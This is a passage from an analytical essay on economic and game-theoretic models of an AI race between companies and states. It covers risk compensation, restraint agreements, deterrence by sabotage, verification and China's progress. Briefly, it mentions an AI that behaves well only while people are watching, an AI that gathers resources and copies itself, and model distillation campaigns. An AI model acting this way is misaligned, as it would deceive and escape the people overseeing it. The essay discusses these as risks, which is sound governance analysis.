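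They also consider the case where the loser's AI can do harm too. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. In the simplest case, with two ignorant teams and both μ and e set to 1, the risk rises from 50% to 75%. This version may be closer to the AI race, where a company that comes second still builds and releases its model.

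A side that cares more about avoiding disaster is also under pressure to take shortcuts. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, based on research about military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. Under that assumption, they find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when its rival is an autocracy than when its rival is another democracy.

Both models let each side choose its precautions only once, so neither side can watch the other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes that limit. In its model, two companies advance their technology until they decide to stop for good, and each would stop if it knew the other would. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because a company that stopped would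 fall behind before its rival reacted. But when the companies only partly trust each other, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also from 2026, the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, study what happens when a company learns of its rival's internal models only after a delay. They find that a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

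This result is compatible with that of Armstrong and colleagues because the two concern different things a company might learn about its rival. Learning how capable its rival is can lead a company to rush, but it can pause more safely if it knows the rival has paused. An inspector who could confirm that a company had paused, without revealing how good its unreleased model was, might make it safer for rivals to pause without prompting them to rush. That would be hard to arrange, since evidence of what a company is training tends to show how far it has got.

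### The laggard with little to lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' public race, the danger is greatest when the teams are level and shrinks as the leader pulls away. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that the danger can instead shrink when the laggard catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the summary of their work published by GovAI, a research group on AI governance, describes states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it uses the technology even while behind, and the shared risk then falls if it draws level.

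Suppose that two rivals face the same stakes (W = 1, C = 9) and that each thinks the other has a 5% chance of losing control. The leader sees a 30% chance of being beaten if it waits, and the laggard sees a 90% chance. By the formula in the last section, the leader will accept a risk of about 4% and the laggard about 13%. The laggard accepts more risk only because it expects to lose if it waits, so it gives up less by gambling.

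A lagging state is dangerous only when both conditions in the GovAI summary hold. If it doesn't much mind losing, it has no need to gamble, and if it is far behind, it can't win even by gambling. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can always foresee such a gamble and cut its own safety just enough to defeat it. But if luck or surprise can carry the laggard past the leader, the leader can no longer rule out a successful gamble.

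When a leader pulls further ahead, the danger falls if the laggard gives up but may rise if the laggard decides to gamble. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find a similar pattern when they study who should get subsidized computing power. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A small subsidy to one developer may do harm, but a large enough one makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer's rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety.

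Even a subsidy to the more careful developer can backfire. Jensen and colleagues model two developers, one of which thinks a disaster would be twice as bad as the other does. For many of the parameter values they try, it is safer to subsidise the less careful developer. If the careful developer gets the money, its rival sacrifices safety to keep up, and the careful developer can't always make up for that. If the less careful developer gets the money, it feels less pressure, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to keep up.

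The result changes if the two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. When only the winner's AI can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, helping the other developer is better. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and did not prove that they always hold. The patterns still cast doubt on the idea that helping the more responsible company must make the race safer.

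### Safer technology and bolder use

A new safety technique can lead a developer to build when it would otherwise have waited, or to choose a more dangerous project if it is already building. Economists call this risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may drive faster.

Suppose a developer will accept a risk of up to 10%. It could release an AI that only advises people, at a 5% risk, or one that acts on its own, which earns far more but carries an 18% risk. It releases the adviser. Then someone finds a technique that halves both risks. The adviser's risk would now be 2.5%, but the AI that acts on its own is now within the limit at 9%, so the developer releases that one. The technique has led the developer to take a 9% risk instead of a 5% one.

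The GovAI summary limits the effect to cases in which competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. In the example, a developer that would accept a 20% risk was already going to release the system that acts on its own. It has no riskier system to release instead, so safety research that halves the system's risk lowers the actual risk from 18% to 9%. Safety research is therefore most valuable when developers are already releasing the most dangerous systems they can. This offers little reassurance in a race, because AI developers can usually build something more powerful the next year.

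Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents an interactive version of this group of models. It begins with a similar story, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

It is unclear how far real AI developers behave like this. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the logic but does not claim that it holds in any particular field. A commenter on the post suggests that AI labs differ from other people mainly in what they believe about the danger. If so, a new technique might affect a lab's behaviour less than evidence that changed its estimate of the risk.

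Risk compensation also works against an effect described in the last section, that a rival has less reason to gamble when a developer becomes safer. If the developer uses the whole safety improvement from a new technique to take on a bolder project, its AI is no safer in practice. Its rival then has more reason to gamble, because it faces a competitor that is just as dangerous and more powerful.

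### Whether safety really costs speed

Nearly all of these results assume that precautions slow a developer down. Rendall and colleagues state as fact that AGI is faster and easier to build if its makers ignore safety. Tan calls this slowdown an "alignment tax". But an unreliable AI is also less useful. An assistant that ignores instructions or deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and hard to sell, and buyers of cars or baby seats will pay extra for safety. If safer systems also perform better, a competitor has less reason to skip precautions and may gain by being more careful than its rivals.

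Armstrong and colleagues' model shows what happens if this is partly true. Suppose some safety work makes up for the performance it takes away, so that full precautions lower a team's performance by half a point instead of a whole one. Abandoning them then gains a team only half as much, which has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero if the teams know nothing, from 67% to 33% with private knowledge, and from 67% to 42% with public knowledge. With five teams, it is still between 60% and 67%. The risk still rises with enmity and knowledge, and it is still higher with five teams than with two. If precautions have no effect on performance, or improve it, every team takes them and the danger from the race disappears.

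Jensen and colleagues include the objection in their model as a number, θ, which sets how much harder an AI becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A negative θ means that capability and safety help each other. The value of θ determines some of their conclusions and barely affects others.

Whether more expensive computing power would make AI safer depends heavily on θ. A higher price makes developers buy less computing power for both performance and safety. Lower performance helps safety if θ is positive, but less safety work hurts it. If performance and safety each improve with the square root of computing power, a higher price makes disaster less likely when θ is above 1 and more likely when it is below 1. Someone who believes that safety and capability mostly go together, and so that θ is low, should therefore doubt that restricting chips makes a race between equals safer.

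The case for a small subsidy to the more productive developer also depends on θ, although less so if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In that case, subsidizing the more productive developer does more good than giving its rival the same subsidy, unless θ is below −1, which would mean that greater capability made AI much safer. If every developer's AI can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive one is the worse choice at low values of θ, because the developer left behind cuts corners. A very large subsidy to one developer reduces the risk at every value of θ shown.

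The laggard's gamble makes sense only if shortcuts improve its chances, so the argument holds only to the extent that safety slows development. Risk compensation doesn't depend on that trade-off, because it arises when more dangerous uses earn more, as they do even when customers value safety. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. Buyers want a safe car, but its maker still has to decide whether to let it drive itself only on motorways or in cities as well, and better technology makes city driving more tempting.

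How far the objection holds for loss of control depends on the precaution. Customers notice whether an AI follows instructions, so competition rewards a developer for getting that right. But they can't easily distinguish an AI that shares its makers' goals from one that behaves well only while people are watching. Testing a model for extra months before launch, or deciding not to release it, adds little that customers would pay for and gives rivals time to catch up. A race may therefore produce AI that is more reliable in everyday use while developers neglect the precautions that would prevent a loss of control.

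## When holding back serves a racer's own interest

According to several recent papers, a state that takes the danger seriously would hold back as long as its rival did, as in a stag hunt. People who defend racing think instead that two rivals who agreed to stop would each cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an influential case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy, and a rival's promise to stop is hard to trust because breaking it could bring that dominance. Advocates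 of racing therefore tend to regard attempts to reach an agreement as naive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for racing, which they say rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. Defenders of racing also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and hope to use still more capable ones to do some of the research. If so, a pause to allow more safety research would achieve less than it seems to.

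### How much danger changes the game

A short calculation shows when a state would cheat on an agreement. Suppose that mutual restraint means nobody builds a superintelligence, and call that outcome 0. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −C. A state that races while its rival holds back is sure to win, but its AI causes a catastrophe with probability p. On average it gets 1 − p(1 + C), which is better than 0 only if

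p < 1/(1 + C).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is a risk of 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Above the crossover, a state that knows its rival is holding back will hold back too.

The formula does not include how bad it is to lose, because a state deciding whether to cheat is comparing racing alone with neither side racing, and it doesn't lose in either case. The harm of losing matters when a state suspects that its rival will race, because it then does better to race as well. So Aschenbrenner's warning about living under a rival's dominance gives a state a reason to fear that its rival will cheat, but not a reason to cheat when it expects the rival to hold back.

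The more a state prefers victory to mutual restraint, the more it is tempted to cheat. Katzke and Futerman point out that advocates of racing usually give a defensive reason, which is to stop an adversary from getting superintelligence first. Mutual restraint also achieves this, so a state that wants nothing more gains little extra by winning, and even a low risk is enough to make restraint the better choice. A state that wants to dominate others, or that badly wants the medicines and wealth a safe superintelligence might bring, will cheat at much higher levels of risk.

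Real states might agree to go slower without agreeing to stop. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI first, and that each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first country gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger, whoever wins.

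Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, so the left side is 1.8. The table shows what one country can expect when the danger is below 1.8 and when it is above.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 4 |
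| Only its rival accelerates | 4.2 | 2.2 |

When c is 1, the country gains by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, the country does better to stay at the baseline if its rival does, so the game is a stag hunt. But if the rival accelerates, the country does better to accelerate too, however large c is, because it incurs c either way. This is Tan's cancellation effect. In this model, a greater danger can make restraint stable, but it never rules out a race.

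Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger. If one thinks c is 1 and the other thinks it is 3, the first will accelerate whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will accelerate too. Restraint therefore depends on both countries believing in the danger and each knowing that the other does.

### The threat of racing later

Countries can also revise their choices as they go. In a second version of the RAND model they choose again every round, and in each round there is some chance, h, that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then they earn money from the AI they already have. If neither country reacts to what the other did before, restraint is stable when

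h × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < (1 − h) × (earnings from shared restraint − earnings from accelerating alone).

The earnings help only if careful development is the more profitable kind. If faster development also sells better, they make the temptation worse.

The prospects improve if a country can punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. With the interim earnings left out, their formulas imply that restraint holds if

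c > h × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If h is 10%, the danger needed in the example falls from 1.8 to 0.18. This is because a racer that cheats has only one round before its rival does the same, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round.

That assumes the rival notices at once. If it takes five rounds to notice, the chance that AGI arrives during the cheat's head start is 41%, and the danger needed rises to 0.74. With c at 1, which was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once, a country will keep to the baseline if its rival would notice cheating within seven rounds, but will cheat if noticing would take eight. Near the finish, the rival has to notice sooner. If h is 50%, it has to notice after a single round. The threat would fail if both countries knew which round would be the last, because a country that cheated in that round would face no later retaliation. Neither would then hold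 back in the last round, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result for two profit-seeking companies, and their model includes the possibility of a danger so great that racing is no longer stable. The danger in the model depends on how far the most advanced AI has moved ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, steady restraint cannot last, even if each company learns instantly what its rival is doing. When it is moderate, racing and restraint can both be stable, but restraint may last only if the companies learn of each other's actions soon enough. When it is high, restraint can last however long that news takes to arrive.

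Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from RAND's because in their model a leading company can reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up. In the RAND model, one side's restraint does nothing if the other accelerates. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples of moderate risk, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up once the rival catches up, loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit. They also assume that safety research advances at a fixed speed while the companies pause, which defenders of racing deny.

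### When a state would pause alone

Roussel and colleagues take a position between these two, because in their model a state that pauses can still win safely. The example below has two evenly matched states, with W at 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. The model's parameter for technological uncertainty, σ, is set to 0.1. Each state's prospects are as follows.

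| | Its chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| It races, the rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| It pauses, the rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so racing is worthwhile only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win by 24.3 points. It lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 3 points, because the rival will probably win anyway. A state therefore pauses alone only if C is above about 8.9.

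When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. For each value of C, the table shows how confident a state must be that the other will pause before it will pause too.

| C | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 8 | 3% |

The more a state fears catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause too. A state with little fear needs good evidence of this, but a very fearful one can pause even if the chance is small, because it loses so much if both race when both could have paused.

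For states that are not equal, let L be the chance that a state loses if both make the same choice, and s the safety level of a state that races, here 0.85. A state pauses in response to a pause once

C > [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1,

and it pauses alone once

C > [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × L − 1.

Roussel and colleagues use these thresholds to define four outcomes, which they call Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. The next table compares two equal states with a pair in which the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice.

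| Outcome | Equal states | Leader wins 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Each pauses only if the other does (Trust) | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

Trust is a problem only between states that are fairly close in the race. Once the leader has about an 80% chance of winning, any danger great enough to make the laggard pause would also make the leader pause, whatever it expects the laggard to do.

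Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2. A state that pauses alone then still wins 32% of the time, so it gives up less. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the two states always does. σ instead changes how often the slower state wins, much as luck does in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Lowering the winner's advantage, W, to 0.7 also helps. With σ back at 0.1, the thresholds are then about 0.8 and 5.9.

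The model gives both states the same C, but its thresholds can also be applied to each state's own estimate of C. If one state puts C at 1 and an equal rival puts it at 5, the first races whatever the rival does, and the second races because the first does. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. These show that concern has spread, but not whether the officials who would order a pause put C nearer to 1 or to 9.

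### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' main premise, that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any army, but argue that this premise makes racing a bad idea. A rival that believes it has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win the race itself. But the case for racing assumes that states understand the stakes, and a project this large would be very hard to hide. If the rival has good reason to expect victory, the leader cannot count on winning.

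The same premise makes loss of control both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. To get so far ahead that no other country could catch up, it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave its makers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a democracy that races to protect itself from foreign tyranny may end up with tyranny at home.

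This argument does not apply to someone who expects AI to give its leading country a large but gradual advantage, like that of the countries that industrialised early. But such a person has less reason to accept a high risk, because losing would be less terrible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the losers completely. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about this. Some fear that advanced AI could end nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or by building an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, even ones devised by a superintelligence.

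Katzke and Futerman concede that a state can understand all the dangers and still build. In their example, the United States accepts a 10% risk of losing control because it sees a 20% chance that China will otherwise build a superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country can influence what its opponent does. The argument that racing defeats itself therefore supports an agreement much better than it supports one country stopping on its own.

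For such an agreement to work, each side must fear at least one of the three dangers enough to prefer that nobody races, but not every side has to fear loss of control. A government that dismisses the idea of rogue AI might still hold back to avoid a war with a nuclear power. The danger of concentrated power is a weaker basis for agreement, because leaders who expect to hold that power may find it attractive.

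### Deterring a race with threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain a state that has no such fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each major power knows that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened to put it far ahead. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. The three say MAIM may soon exist because AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

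Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or with tampering that corrupts a model. At the extreme, states could destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the RAND example with c at 1, a country that accelerated alone got 7.8 instead of 7. If successful sabotage would lower that payoff by 4, a 20% chance of it would cancel the gain. A higher chance would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

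Deterrence does not require both sides to believe that humans could lose control of AI. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, a state might threaten sabotage because it fears misaligned AI or because it fears its rival's advantage. A government that thinks superintelligence would be perfectly obedient has an especially strong reason to stop a rival from getting it. But the state making the threat does have to believe that AI will be powerful, and the racer has to believe the threat is serious. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen evidence of it. A government that dismisses superintelligence won't risk a war to prevent it.

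Even a worried government might not act. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over activity that looks harmless. Cyberattacks alone might not be enough to stop a large project. Rendall and colleagues cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work. But Rendall and colleagues add that a state might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They consider this most likely if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

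By then there might be little time left to act, so a state that waits for clear evidence before sabotaging a rival's project may be too late. If it strikes on weak evidence, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. Deterrence therefore also needs good information about the rival and some shared idea of which projects would provoke an attack. Deterrence also gives states a reason to leave their AI projects exposed. If a company protects its data centres and models well enough to keep out thieves, they become harder to sabotage, which weakens the threat that was holding its own country back.

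Katzke and Futerman count the likelihood of such attacks among the dangers of racing, while Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of them will keep the peace. Both may be right, because a state whose threat is credible enough to deter most races will still have to carry it out if another state misjudges it.

### What one side can check about the other

Any agreement needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives to cooperate help only if the United States and China can share information and verify each other's commitments. Katzke and Futerman agree that checks are needed but think they can be far from perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less certainty a state needs before it holds back (see the confidence table above). They expect trust to grow by itself once each side has watched the other comply for a while.

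Their reasoning is sound if both sides are in a stag hunt. If one side is in a prisoner's dilemma, it will cheat whenever it thinks it won't be caught, so checks have to be able to detect deliberate concealment. A state can't see directly which game its rival is playing and has to judge how the rival weighs victory against catastrophe. What Chinese and American officials really believe about the danger therefore matters as much as what inspectors can find.

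Proving compliance also tends to give away secrets, as it would between companies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency–security tradeoff and say it explains why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman draw on related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that control is easiest when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when the technology is not integrated into the wider economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project meets both, because satellites can see the enormous data centres it would need and no economy depends on a system that does not yet exist. States could also separate the computers that train such a system from those that run military AI, so that inspecting the first would reveal little about the second. Whistleblowers,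 outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips would provide further evidence.

This probably overstates how easy it is to tell a forbidden project from a permitted one. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence, training the next commercial model or answering customers' questions. The frontier developers described earlier use the same kinds of chips for all their work, and a more capable commercial model may be a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests measure its abilities badly. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

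A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a ban on superintelligence, although better methods would gradually make any fixed limit less effective. Outside evaluators working inside companies could see much more than a satellite can. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could make restraint easier to sustain by revealing a company's progress before it releases a model. Between states, the same arrangement would mean that each country lets people its rival trusts into its most closely guarded laboratories. A government that feared for its lead would find that hard to accept, even though the need for such access would grow as the race became closer.

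## How close China is and whether it is racing

The United States could slow down without inspectors if it could be sure of staying ahead. In the accepted-risk formula, q is the chance that a rival gets there first if an actor waits. When the rival is China, q depends on how far behind China is, how long the United States waits, and whether China is trying to build a superintelligence at all. American officials often assume they know the answers. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

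### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind American models, based on scores across dozens of tests. In written testimony to a US House committee on China, Kyle Chan said only that the lag was "several months or more".

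Epoch measures the lag in months between the public release of the first American model to reach a certain score and the release of the first Chinese model to match it. This probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models in-house for months before release, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason, though that figure is one writer's personal estimate.

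The gap also varies by skill. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, where an AI writes, runs and corrects software with little human help. AI research is mostly software work, so the gap may be narrowest in the skill that would let an AI help design its successor.

If China is seven months behind America, it may need more than seven months to reach America's current level. If American companies used AI to make 14 months of ordinary progress in the last seven, a country without that help would need 14 months to cover the same ground, unless it could copy some of the work.

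### How much China's progress depends on America's

Chinese companies do copy some American AI work, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates from past improvements in AI that this alone should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The remaining gap is close to the lag that Epoch measures, although ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce.

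ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to save effort, because a follower benefits in other ways too. It can buy the same training data months later for a fraction of the price, read about techniques others have proved, or steal a model outright. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any of this help.

Chinese companies are copying American models on a large scale. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese companies had collected some 16 million exchanges with its models. About 13 million of these came from a campaign by MiniMax that concentrated on agentic coding. In September Anthropic disclosed a campaign by Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, but when a model writes code on a customer's computer, the customer can still see each action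 it takes, and a competitor can train on those actions. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them.

Some Chinese researchers also describe themselves as followers. Yao Shunyu, a leading AI researcher at Tencent who used to work at OpenAI, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese teams are confident they can reproduce a method within months once someone has shown that it works. He added that few are willing to try untested ideas (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

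If this is right, an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models and ideas to learn from. This is better evidence about the effect of a pause on q than the earlier analogies with arms races, but it is indirect, because nobody has watched Chinese companies work without an American leader to follow. The estimates also assume that China would keep funding and organising its research as it does now.

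### What China is trying to build

China's official plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an initiative called "AI Plus". Its targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Chan told the committee that AI Plus and an earlier plan from 2017 aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, research, education and government services. Hospitals and factories can use cheap, reliable models for this, even if those models are months behind the best.

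Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence, partly because it does not show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that its leaders do not obviously talk or act in public as if they were trying to get there first. Most of the leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, which would be strange for a country to allow if it hoped to win by keeping a decisive technology to itself. But public conduct is limited evidence, since a government with a secret project would not announce it. Chan also notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defence.

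Chinese officials see themselves as competing with the United States. In September 2026 a top official called AI the main battleground of the two countries' rivalry, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Xi Jinping, China's leader, has said that AI will determine whether the country can compete globally, and he is pushing for an AI industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Engineers at Chinese companies told Mint that extinction seems remote while they are still trying to catch up. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that people at American companies may see more alarming behaviour because their models are more advanced.

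Some Chinese companies go further. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has published the roadmap to superintelligence mentioned earlier. Zhipu, a Beijing company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Both remarks appear in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), who has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Such beliefs could change quickly. In August, an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026), described leading institutions and companies around the world as turning from AGI to superintelligence.

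Whether China is racing or only catching up matters much more if America stops developing frontier AI than if it continues. If America continues and one of its companies builds a superintelligence, Chinese companies following at their usual distance would build one too within a year or so, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to race. If America stops, a country that wants to be first would continue alone, while a country that wants useful AI and independence from American suppliers would have little reason to take the most dangerous steps before anyone else.

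### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese regulators have for some time described the risk of losing control of AI. This matters because a Chinese government that saw no danger would have little reason to hold back even if America did. In the 2025 edition of its AI safety framework, the cyberspace regulator warned of sudden leaps in intelligence after which an AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. In the 2026 edition it added that AI is increasingly able to deceive. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In the same speech he criticised countries that put their own security above that of others, apparently referring to American limits on chip exports.

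In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The article does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a sign of a policy change. The meaning of its central phrase is also uncertain, because some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "burst" of intelligence, which less strongly suggests AI improving itself out of control. The article is therefore good evidence that the Party allows its members to discuss extinction as a serious possibility. It is much weaker evidence of C, how bad the leadership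 thinks a catastrophe would be, and no evidence of how much China would give up to avoid one.

The public case for China to continue developing frontier AI is easier to find. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI poses threats, including to Communist Party rule, especially if foreign adversaries exploit it. Leaders who think this way may fear an American superintelligence more than a Chinese one that escapes control.

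### Whether talk of a race creates one

In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the threat on purpose. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain overstated a foreign danger.

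The belief that China is racing can change what both countries do, and it may become true even if it starts out false. American officials who believe it restrict China's supply of chips and urge American companies to move faster. Chinese officials see an attempt to hold their country back and invest more in domestic chips and models. The Americans then cite that investment as proof that China was racing all along.

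Chinese readers' reactions to Amodei's essay on slowing AI, described below, show signs of this. *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. The day after the essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely shared blog post that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same systems if he held back. He also compared Anthropic's gaining sole control of the most advanced AI to Hitler's getting the atomic bomb first. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that most replies on Chinese forums supported him, and that the Chinese engineers who know the American AI community best are starting to see that community as driven by hostility to China. American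 advocates of racing express much the same fear about China as Liu does about Anthropic. But one post and its comments cannot show what officials think, and Liu already worked at DeepSeek before the essay appeared.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser objects to Amodei's description of China as a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not cover the leaders who would have to negotiate.

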